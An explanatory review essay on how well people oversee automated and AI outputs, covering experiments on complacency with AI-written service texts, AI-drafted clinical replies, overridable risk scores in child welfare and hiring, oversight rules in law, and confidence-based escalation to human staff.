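More complacent participants were more likely to accept wrong outputs. With each extra point of complacency, the odds of acceptance rose by about 75 percent for the post about 24/7 opening, 70 percent for the retail employees' feedback report, 60 percent for the post about free shipping, and 40 percent for the car dealer's email. If someone had a 50 percent chance of accepting the feedback report, a person one point more complacent would have a chance of about 63 percent.

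The two correct social media posts showed no significant link with complacency. This suggests that complacent people were worse at telling wrong posts from right ones, not just readier to accept everything. The evidence is inconclusive because the estimate for one correct post is so imprecise that its link with complacency could be as strong as the free-shipping post's.

All of these links are correlations between a rating and a decision. Complacency may have led people to accept wrong outputs, or people may have judged their own diligence by what they had just done. Either way, a link with complacency is not enough to show that accountability affects decisions. Among the retail employees, low accountability was linked to more acceptance through complacency (0.11 in log-odds, where 0 means no link), but the remaining direct link was −0.08, so the two nearly cancelled out. For the free-shipping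 post, the corresponding links were 0.14 and −0.28, so people who felt less accountable were, if anything, slightly less likely to accept the error.

Individual differences also mattered more than Le and Kunz's discussion suggests. Each extra point of readiness to use AI roughly doubled the retail employees' odds of accepting the wrong report, which contained a false claim about customer reviews. Le and Kunz instead emphasize that readiness, effort to learn AI and work experience had no significant link with complacency. Work experience had no significant link with acceptance either, although more than a quarter of the employees had spent over ten years in retail.

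Le and Kunz also distinguish complacency from overreliance, in which people defer to AI because they think it has more expertise. In the car dealer experiment, people who felt less accountable were more complacent but did not rely on the AI significantly more. The indirect effect on acceptance was significant through complacency but not through overreliance. However, the two indirect effects did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not rule out overreliance as an explanation.

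### How many people caught the errors?

Le and Kunz's article does not give the share of participants who accepted each output, either overall or by instruction. The overall shares can be estimated from two measures of how well a regression fits, Cox and Snell's R² and Nagelkerke's R². If p is the share who accepted,

Cox and Snell's R² / Nagelkerke's R² = 1 − (p^p × (1 − p)^(1 − p))².

For the car dealer's email, the ratio is between 0.57 and 0.61, allowing for rounding. That corresponds to an acceptance rate of either 82–85 percent or 15–18 percent, and the regression coefficients suggest the higher range. The same method gives rough estimates for the other outputs in the first three experiments.

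| Output | Planted error | Estimated share who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| First social media post | None | 77–88% |
| Second social media post | None | 70–83% |
| Third social media post | Open 24/7 | 34–66% |
| Fourth social media post | Free shipping on all orders | 84–88% |
| Feedback report (retail employees) | Praise for colour options | 42–58% |
| Car dealer's email | Offer also valid in the showroom | 82–85% |

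About half of the retail employees accepted the incorrect report. Participants accepted the free-shipping post about as often as the correct posts, so as a group they showed almost no sensitivity to its error. The few who rejected it may have disliked something else about it.

Employees were better at catching the wrong opening hours than the false offer of free shipping. A small clothes shop that never closes is implausible, so a reader might object without remembering the timetable. Free shipping on every order is a common offer, so only someone who compares the post with the client's instructions will see that it is wrong. Software that writes plausible text may therefore produce mostly errors like the shipping offer, which employees cannot catch by general knowledge.

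### Workload, teams and outcomes

The refund experiment also varied how complicated the refund procedure was and how busy participants imagined themselves to be. Low accountability was most strongly linked to complacency when the procedure was complicated and the imagined workload was high (0.37). In the other three combinations, the link was between 0 and 0.14 and not significant.

This fits the engineering finding that people neglect monitoring when they have other tasks. But participants in the flight simulations had to track a target and pump fuel, while those in the refund experiment only read that they had several urgent tasks waiting. The interaction was also barely significant, and the effect of workload was inconsistent, because with a simple procedure the link disappeared when workload was high (0.001).

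Participants decided whether to accept the refund report, but the article does not analyse those decisions. It does report that more complacent people were less willing to oversee AI output. In the clinic experiment, this link appeared only among participants who believed they were working in a team. Le and Kunz suggest that people in teams expect someone else to check, as second approvers may do. This measure of willingness does not show how many people noticed the doctor's missing break.

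In the warranty experiment, some participants learned that the company would judge them by whether they followed its procedures, and others that it would judge them by results, including customer satisfaction and the company's interests. More complacent participants were more inclined to make commission errors when judged by procedure (0.43), but not when judged by results (−0.09). Across both groups, the link was not significant (0.20), although Le and Kunz's summary presents more commission errors as a general consequence of complacency.

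Kunz and Le recommend holding employees accountable for results, because employees who answer only for following procedures may follow them without thinking. That requires someone to find out the results. A customer who wrongly loses a warranty claim may complain, and the company can trace the mistake. But if a customer gets a cold reply and quietly shops elsewhere, nobody can hold the employee accountable.

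### Errors that contradict a supplied fact

The planted errors all meet the main requirements for a well-defined error. The shop's timetable, the customer reviews and the refund request provided a standard, which participants received before the AI's output. The article does not say whether they could look at this material again while deciding. If they couldn't, the experiments tested memory as well as diligence.

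The warranty letter comes closest to requiring judgement, because the diagnostic report gave a defect only as a possible cause. But a careful reader could still see that the letter did not address the possible defect or the warranty's cover for manufacturing faults. No task involved judging whether a reply was too cold or a goodwill payment too small.

The experiments therefore test whether the engineering findings carry over to a service setting, but not to an ill-defined task. They suggest that people can overlook well-defined errors in office work as they do in a simulated plant. However, the scenarios were short, and most participants had no experience of the job they imagined doing. Le and Kunz acknowledge that imagining a role cannot fully reproduce professional behaviour, and they recommend field experiments with companies.

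### Suggested replies in customer support

Companies have run such field studies, but to measure other outcomes. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled agents worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality.

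The loss of quality among skilled agents could reflect errors they failed to correct. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post, quotes the researchers as observing that top workers increasingly followed the AI's recommendations even though these slightly reduced the quality of their conversations. This resembles automation bias, since the agents followed advice worse than their own judgement. But a lower average could come from many slightly worse replies or a few seriously wrong ones. The main results do not separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so they cannot show what share of the wrong ones agents caught.

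*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that recorded in more detail what agents did with suggestions. The researchers worked with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which employs two of them. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents had an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

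Agents used suggestions in 21.5 percent of chats, and when they used one, they sent it unchanged about three-quarters of the time. Over the four weeks, they sent more suggestions unchanged, but the share they edited stayed about the same. Agents may have grown complacent, or they may have learned which suggestions they could safely send. To tell which, someone would have to mark the suggestions as right or wrong.

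Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent, or about six seconds, and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, though customers rated only about 15 percent of chats. Customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before.

Repeat contacts are this experiment's closest measure of errors, since a customer given a wrong diagnosis may return, but they can't reveal occasional mistakes. If 2 percent of suggestions were wrong, and agents used about a fifth of all suggestions without catching any of the errors, only about 0.4 percent of chats would contain an uncorrected error, while 38 percent of customers returned in any case. A customer who received too large a refund would also have no reason to return.

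The assistant also led customers to send shorter messages, fewer pictures and more brief replies of agreement. They may simply have had less to explain. But this could also weaken oversight, because a picture of the wrong item or a detailed complaint is independent evidence that a diagnosis is wrong, and a customer who just answers "yes" to a confident but mistaken diagnosis provides less of that evidence.

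Ratings fell and repeat contacts rose among the agents who had the highest ratings before the experiment. Ni and colleagues doubt that these agents relied too much on the AI, because they used it less than others and were more sceptical of it. The agents also spent longer in other chats and took longer to reply, so the assistant may have disrupted their routines. If so, better checking would not have prevented the loss of quality.

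### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors and nurses also review AI-written replies to patients' messages, and mistakes in these can be dangerous. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such replies. In one, Chen and colleagues had AI draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Doctors judged that about 7 percent of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

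Clinicians who tried such drafts in their daily work used few of them. In the live studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, usage rates were mostly 12 to 20 percent, though one group reached about 36 percent in a later period. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of drafts. The system also drafted replies to messages that needed no answer, which gave staff more to review.

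A low rate of use does not show that clinicians could tell good drafts from bad ones. A clinician who used one draft in five, chosen at random, would on average discard 80 percent of both the dangerous drafts and the sound ones. Unless the clinician also corrected the drafts they kept, replies based on them would be as likely to be dangerous as if every draft had been used.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts in live trials needed editing before clinicians sent them. Researchers often measured this editing by edit distance, which counts how much of the text changed. Edit distance doesn't show whether clinicians corrected the errors that matter. Rewriting three sentences to sound friendlier while leaving a wrong dose in place would produce a much larger edit distance than correcting the dose by changing one digit.

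In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, included in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, replied no faster and wrote longer messages. In another study in the review, retina specialists wrote answers to 21 questions with and without AI, and graders rated the specialists' AI-assisted answers highest for overall quality. This study comes closer to testing oversight because the graders assessed the final answers, but it does not show whether the specialists corrected the AI's errors or merely added to good drafts.

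Missing information may be a particular problem. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) reports an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI drafts often lacked clinical context. A doctor who knows the patient may notice that a draft ignores last month's operation. A colleague covering the inbox would have to open the record to learn about the operation, much as the retail employee must open the refund request.

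### AI-written notes

Software can also write up a conversation that the employee took part in. *For the record*, a review of such software in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. This fall of almost nine-tenths is far better than most participants managed in Le and Kunz's experiments.

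A clinician who was at the consultation has an advantage over the retail employee, because they can check the text against their own memory. Speech recognition errors may also be easier to spot, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Newer systems summarize a whole consultation from its audio and may leave things out. According to the review, these omissions may be especially hard to find.

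Checking also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. A draft saves time only if editing it is quicker than writing the note from scratch, and a clinician with a full waiting room will be tempted to skim.

The difficulty may be greater in social care. A social worker who uses similar software to write up a home visit can also check the note against memory, but there may be no test result or prescription to expose a mistake later. Some errors would still be clear, such as naming the wrong child, but others would depend on judgement, such as describing a parent as "hostile" when a colleague would have written "frightened".

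### Comparison with the engineering experiments

In the engineering experiments, people caught between about a quarter and more than 80 percent of the planted errors. In Le and Kunz's first three experiments, estimated catch rates range from about 12 percent for the free-shipping post to somewhere between a third and two-thirds for the wrong opening hours. The ranges overlap, but they do not show whether service work makes errors harder to catch.

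Le and Kunz had no group who did the work without AI, which is the main obstacle to judging how much of the failure was due to the AI. The comparison groups in the plant and flight experiments avoided nearly all the errors, but some of Le and Kunz's participants who accepted free shipping on all orders might have made the same mistake if they had written the post themselves.

The participants also saw very different amounts of correct output before an error. In one plant experiment, the students received 18 correct diagnoses before the false one. Participants in the service experiments saw at most two correct posts before an error, and in five of the six experiments, the only output they saw was wrong. They overlooked errors without first seeing a run of correct outputs from that software. They may have trusted it because they had used other AI tools, read carelessly because nothing real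 was at stake, or forgotten the facts.

Alibaba's experiment included a randomly chosen group of agents who worked without suggestions. If experts had also marked a random sample of suggestions and replies as right or wrong, the company could have compared how often agents sent a wrong diagnosis with and without suggestions.

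## What happens when staff can overrule automated judgements about people?

Many public agencies and employers give staff predictions about people, such as whether a child will come to harm or an applicant will stay in a job, in the form of scores or recommendations that staff can overrule. Unlike Alibaba's suggested diagnoses, which experts could mark as right or wrong, these predictions cannot be checked when staff have to act on them. The outcome may become known months later or never, and the decision itself can change it.

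### What counts as an error about a person?

Suppose a child protection agency uses a score to predict whether it will place a child in foster care within two years. The software may miscalculate the score, for example by counting zero earlier reports about a family that has had five. This error is well defined because anyone with access to the family's file can demonstrate it.

A correctly calculated score may still be a poor prediction, but one case cannot show that it is. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a tool of this kind in Colorado, whose highest score corresponded to a 48 percent chance of removal from home. If a child with that score stays at home, that does not show the prediction was wrong, since it gave that outcome a 52 percent chance. Testing the tool requires following many such children to see whether the agency removes about 48 in every 100.

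The children at greatest risk are not always those whom an investigation would help most, so even an accurate prediction of risk does not determine which family to investigate. Suppose a visit would reduce one child's risk from 40 to 38 percent and another's from 20 to 10 percent. If the agency can visit only one family, it should visit the second child's, even though that child has the lower risk score.

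The predicted outcome may also differ from what staff want to prevent. The agency itself decides which children to place in foster care, so a tool trained on past removals could predict future ones accurately and still repeat any prejudice in those past decisions.

Whether an override counts as a correction depends on what the decision was for, and the people involved may disagree about that. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* considers organisations in which a supervisor introduces an algorithm to achieve strategic goals, but other staff make the final decisions. These staff can work against the supervisor's goals, either because their own goals differ or because they lack information. For example, if a loan officer overrides the algorithm and approves a risky loan to give a young couple a start, a manager who wants fewer defaults will see an error, though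 the officer may see a correction.

Supporters of discretion argue that staff have information the software lacks, such as what a caller has just reported or how an applicant behaved in an interview. Critics reply that staff use this freedom inconsistently and let their prejudices back into the decision, which can be true even of an employee who has such information.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

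A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do with wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's hotline, where workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, the workers saw a score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculated from administrative records. The score reflected the higher of two risks, that the agency would remove a child from home or that it would receive another report. If the removal score of any child in the report was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. Workers could still decline to investigate these reports if a supervisor approved.

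The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the model missed parts of some families' histories. Most scores were still correct or nearly so. The fault was hard to spot because the tool did not explain its scores or show the data behind them. But workers had the details of the call and could open the records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

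| Reports | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| Would have had the label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the label, after its introduction | 71% |
| Had the label on screen | 66% |
| Had the label on screen by mistake | 57% |

The tool influenced the workers, but they did not always follow it. They investigated 57 percent of the reports labelled by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all labelled reports. They compensated more consistently for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a report that should have had the label, whatever score they saw.

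The workers need not have realised that any score was wrong. Someone who hears that a young child has been alone for two days may order an investigation without thinking much about the score. In many cases, workers seem to have corrected the effect of the fault without diagnosing it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its data. But workers might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records, which would have made them more likely to miss children at risk.

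Some families with a mistaken label may have needed an investigation anyway, so the 57 percent is not an error rate. To count the unnecessary investigations the label caused, the researchers would have to know how many of these families workers would have investigated without it. They had no such comparison because they could not reproduce the fault for reports that predate the tool.

They also had to recalculate the correct scores later, when the records may have changed. For example, the agency may have since identified a different person as the perpetrator. Some scores that now look wrong may therefore have been right at the time, although the researchers think such changes mattered less than the faulty queries.

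### Outcomes that nobody sees

De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether investigators went on to accept families for services, because a decision can agree with the correct score and still be a bad one. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators accepted more than half of those whose scores were too low, but only 15 percent of the others. This suggests that hotline workers had picked out families with real problems, but the check does not cover the families they decided not to investigate.

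Suppose a tool flags 200 families, and workers overrule it on 80, investigate the other 120 and find maltreatment in 60. If 8 of the 80 uninvestigated families also had maltreatment, the workers overruled the tool wisely and found 60 of 68 cases, or 88 percent. If 40 of the 80 did, the workers chose no better than at random and found only 60 of 100 cases. The investigators' files would look the same either way, because they cover only the families investigated.

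Hiring and lending have the same problem. An employer can see how long its employees stay but not how long rejected applicants would have stayed, and a bank cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

Decisions can also change the outcomes used to evaluate them. If a worker's decision to investigate prevents an injury, the child's file shows no injury, and an analyst who counts only later injuries may mistake the investigation for a false alarm.

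### A trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills avoided part of this problem by using hospital records, which also cover children whom the agency never investigated. Their trial in Colorado ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. They could consult the score only for randomly chosen households. The score summarised the family's history but did not use the new report, which the team had just heard read aloud.

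The main measure was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including avoidable emergency visits and visits for injuries, assaults and self-harm. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = .046). Admissions with an injury fell by 21 percent, from an average of 0.17 per child to about 0.13 (p = .068). The agency achieved this without carrying out more investigations.

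This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial but not how to combine them, though other methods gave similar results. None of the six changed significantly on its own at the 5 percent level. Repeat reports and removals did not change significantly either, but the trial had little chance of detecting an effect on removals.

The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often with the tool as without it, so obeying the score does not explain the improvement. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The best evidence is what happened to the children they did not investigate. The two groups of households were alike at the start, so lower harm among these children suggests that a team had judged more accurately who was safe. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score,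 although the difference fell just short of significance. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6 percent when they did not.

There is a possible explanation in the meeting notes. When teams had the score, they mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words such as "new" and "prior", which relate a report to a family's past. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the history, so they could focus on what had changed. The benefit was greatest in complex cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear".

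A manager who judged the tool by how closely teams followed it would therefore have missed its benefit. Staff in this work can use a score well without doing what it seems to recommend.

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it does not directly show whether people improved on the software. The researchers could not let the software decide alone, partly because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. They instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores:

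- Where the team's decision matched this rule, they used the child's actual outcome.
- Where a team had investigated a child whom the rule would have left out, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit. This favours the rule.
- Where the rule would have added an investigation, they tried a range of possible benefits to the child.

Under realistic assumptions about those benefits, children did better with the teams that had the score than under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation goes further than this result supports. However, the comparison assumed a best case for the software that it would probably not achieve.

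### Managers who overruled hiring tests

Letting staff overrule automated judgements worked less well in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers saw each applicant's result as a colour, with green for the most promising, but could still hire someone with a worse result. New employees stayed about 15 percent longer after the test was introduced. Managers who went against its recommendations more often made worse hires on average, even when they had similar applicants to choose from.

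This comparison works without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. If managers overruled the test because they knew something it missed, those who did so more often should have hired better employees than colleagues with similar applicants. They hired worse ones, which suggests that many of the exceptions came from bias or mistaken judgement. But this result is an average, so some exceptions may still have been wise.

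Whether a manager's choice counts as a mistake also depends on how one defines a good hire. According to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the measure was how long people stayed. That matters in an industry where training takes several weeks and the median employee leaves after 99 days. But a manager might knowingly choose a friendly applicant who will leave soon over a rude one who will stay for years. The measure would count this as a mistake even if customers preferred the friendly employee.

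The hotline and hiring results are compatible if hotline workers had more useful extra information than hiring managers did. A hotline worker knows what the caller has just alleged, which can determine whether an investigation is justified but is not included in the score. A hiring manager may have little more than an impression from an interview, and Kahneman and Klein list personnel selectors among the experts who perform poorly. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. In Colorado, for instance, a team had to agree on each decision, which may have prevented some errors that one person would make.

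An employer could test the managers' exceptions more directly. Whenever a manager wanted to hire someone other than the applicant with the best test result, the firm could choose between the two at random. Suppose this happens for 200 vacancies, and the managers' choices stay 90 days on average, while the applicants with the best test results stay 105. The managers' exceptions would then shorten the average stay by 15 days. Because the firm would have hired people by both methods, it would not have to guess how long rejected applicants would have stayed.

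A child protection agency could hardly leave a child in possible danger for such an experiment. Randomising access to the score, as Grimon and Mills did, is easier to defend because staff still make every decision. But it tests the combination of staff and score, and cannot show whether a particular override was right.

### Prejudice on both sides

Judging overrides by average outcomes can hide unequal treatment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In their experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system, which was biased for some participants and programmed to be fair for others.

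Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the automated advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased, and that participants' oversight did not prevent the biased system from discriminating. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). Participants' own biases still affected their choices.

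One explanation is that a pattern of unequal treatment is hard to see when people review recommendations one at a time. Motivation may matter too. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some might not have intervened even if they had recognised the bias.

People may also accept advice mainly when they already agree with it. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Officers who respond this way can reject faulty advice that contradicts their experience, but they will also reject fair advice if their intuition is prejudiced.

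Ethnic prejudice can affect which predictions people accept, even when no software is involved. In an experiment, citizens judging teachers were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants. They took part soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens in other ways.

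Discretion can widen a racial gap even if each decision-maker treats both groups alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. This was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and partly because judges overruled low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Training judges to be consistent would address the second cause but not the differences between counties.

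The child protection studies did not find that the tools widened racial gaps. In Allegheny County, workers investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children after the county introduced the tool. In Colorado, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

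Grimon and Mills estimate that if the agency had followed the Colorado score automatically, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the tool. So the score seems to have counteracted one bias in the teams' decisions, while the teams kept the score from introducing another.

### Do oversight rules assume too much?

Many laws rely on human oversight to make automated judgements acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it appropriately, but that most of the evidence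 suggests they cannot.

Some of Green's evidence comes from policing and the courts. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Like Bainbridge, Green objects that organisations adopt a machine because it outperforms people, then ask those same people to check it.

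Green is equally concerned that a promise of oversight can reassure the public about a tool that an agency should not use at all, and that it shifts blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they had chosen to introduce a system with known weaknesses.

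Rules can encourage bad overrides. Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if staff agree with the software too often. Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 cases, and staff overrule it in 20 to prove their independence. At least 15 of those overrides replace a correct decision, because the software was wrong in only five cases.

Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Green places the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act among policies that call for meaningful oversight by people who have the competence and authority to overrule a system, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too much. Authority to overrule is not enough, since the Joint Research Centre's participants could reject the AI's advice and still did not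 prevent discrimination.

The hotline study is the clearest counterexample to Green's general claim, and he acknowledges it. It also weakens his argument about staff who predict less well than the software, because such staff can still correct individual cases if they have information the software lacks, as the hotline workers did. But extra information does not guarantee good overrides, since the hiring managers could also learn things about applicants that the test did not measure.

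Grimon and Mills present their trial as evidence that human oversight can make decisions both more effective and fairer. This challenges Green's pessimism but supports his proposal that an agency should show, first in laboratory experiments and then through monitoring in use, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that staff can work with it. A randomised trial that measures children's health is far better evidence than most agencies have when they promise that staff will catch a tool's mistakes.

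The disagreement is partly about what oversight includes. Green uses the term for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. Gaube and colleagues also include the work of developers and compliance officers, although they accept that oversight cannot deal with every risk. Oversight in this broader sense could detect the discrimination that the Joint Research Centre's participants let through, and it overlaps with the institutional oversight that Green prefers.

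Green objects to tools that are unjust even when they are accurate, and better overrides would not answer that objection. Even if an agency showed that its staff correct most wrong scores, families could still object to being ranked by their past contact with the authorities. Green would therefore require the agency to publish its justification and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body before using the tool.

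## What changes when the system chooses which cases people see?

Hotline workers in Allegheny County saw every report, so they could go against a wrong score without knowing it was wrong. But in many service systems, people never see most cases. The software settles what it can and hands the rest to a person, which is called escalation. It may hand over a case because of a rule, such as "any refund above £100", or because its estimate of its own uncertainty is too high.

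### From confidence score to resolution

Suppose the electronics shop lets software settle refund requests by chat. A request can go through five steps:

1. The software produces an answer and a score for how confident it is.
2. It compares the score with a threshold. If the score is high enough, it pays or refuses the refund and closes the case.
3. If the score is too low, the case joins a queue for the employees.
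4. An employee takes over the chat, ideally with a record of everything said so far.
5. The employee settles the case.

Wulf and colleagues describe a chatbot from the software company ServiceNow that typically hands the conversation to an employee, if one is available, when its confidence score falls below about 60 percent. It can collect error codes from a technician, but a description such as "a loud grinding noise" will probably lead to a handover. The score measures confidence in what the user wants, not in the chatbot's answer, so software can identify a refund request with 95 percent confidence and still get the refund wrong.

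If a score does give the probability that an answer is right, the best threshold depends on costs. Suppose an employee's time costs £3 per case and a wrong answer costs £20. Handing a case to the employee saves money when the chance of error is above 3/20, or 15 percent, so the threshold should be 85 percent. A threshold of 60 percent would suit the shop only if a wrong answer cost £7.50. These calculations hold only if the employee gets the case right.

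Escalation resembles level 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and determines whether to inform the person. But at level 9 any notice comes after the action, while escalation normally happens before the software acts. The level of automation also varies from case to case with the software's confidence. The designer sets only a threshold. If the software's confidence is above it, the software makes the payment without involving an employee. Otherwise an employee decides, perhaps with a recommendation from the software.

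### Confident errors

Errors the software makes with high confidence never enter the queue, so how many errors reach a person depends on how well the software estimates its own uncertainty. Suppose it would get 400 of 10,000 refund requests wrong if it settled them all. It passes the 1,000 it is least confident about to employees, who get 5 percent of those wrong.

| | Confidence mostly low when wrong | Confidence unrelated to errors |
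|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 1,000 cases handed over | 300 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that no employee sees | 100 | 360 |
| Errors by employees | 50 | 50 |
| Total errors | 150 | 410 |

The employees have the same workload in both columns. In the second, they leave slightly more errors than the 400 the software would have made alone. In general, if p is the software's error rate, s the share of its errors that it hands over, e the share of all cases that it hands over and h the employees' error rate on those cases, escalation reduces errors only if

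p × s > e × h.

Customers may catch some of the errors that employees never see. Suppose half of the 100 confident errors in the first column are refunds that are too large, which nobody reports, and 20 of the other 50 customers complain. The shop then hears about one error in every 450 cases that the software closed, although the true rate is one in 90. It also hears only about errors that hurt customers, so it may make the software more generous even though it is already overpaying.

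Researchers call scores calibrated if they match how often the software is right, as the figures on a confidence display should. Calibration is not enough for escalation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system that gives every answer the same score, equal to its average accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. The shop's software could report 96 percent for all 10,000 requests and be in the second column.

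Scores can also be badly calibrated. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) tested a program that chose how to set up an AI agent for each task. The program's raw confidence scores were so low that nearly every task looked uncertain, whether or not the agent succeeded, so a simple threshold would have sent almost every task to a person.

One method is to ask a language model to state its confidence in words. *LoMASA* (2026), which describes an assistant for preparing sales quotes, cites evidence that these statements tend to be overconfident. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) cites a study in which they sometimes worked better than the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Both can be true, because scores can be too high overall and still be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *LoMASA* adjusts its scores and then chooses thresholds to meet a target error rate, with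 a person as the last stage. This corrects general overconfidence but requires past cases with known correct answers.

Testing the handovers themselves is more direct. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that an AI system for directing customers to the right help achieved precision and recall above 90 percent in simulated conversations. So more than nine in ten of its handovers were appropriate, and it handed over more than nine in ten of the customers who needed a person. But automated and human ratings agreed only about 60 percent of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, so it may be harder to tell which upset customers need a person.

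### Handing over at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on escalation at Alibaba in August 2024. An AI system conducted chats about certain standard problems for 302 randomly chosen workers, while another 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. One algorithm checked customers' messages for frustration, and another checked for requests beyond the AI's abilities. Either algorithm could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over unprompted.

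The researchers matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with chats that had begun similarly but that workers in the other group handled alone.

| Who handed over the chat | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who returned within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |
| Algorithm, for a technical reason | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
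| Algorithm, because of frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker | 12.3% | +10% | −3 points (p < .1) | −0.52 |

The paper estimates durations on a logarithmic scale and reports the results directly as percentages, so its figure of 64.6 percent for the fall in the first row is too high. The table shows the correctly converted percentages.

Workers made up for the AI's technical limits, though this took some extra time. They did worse with customers who were already frustrated, sending them fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought these chats could not be saved. They recommend earlier intervention, since workers who stepped in unprompted did so sooner and ratings fell less. However, the researchers compared chats in which customers had become frustrated with chats that were similar only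 at the start, many of which probably went well. Some of the difference would therefore exist even if workers had tried just as hard. Workers who stepped in unprompted may also have chosen chats they could still save.

The first row is the most relevant to confident errors. No algorithm or worker intervened in these chats, yet ratings fell by almost as much as they did among frustrated customers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's style of communication, because they found no increase in how often customers returned. But their estimate is compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, so some additional wrong answers could have gone unnoticed. Only about one in six of these chats received a rating.

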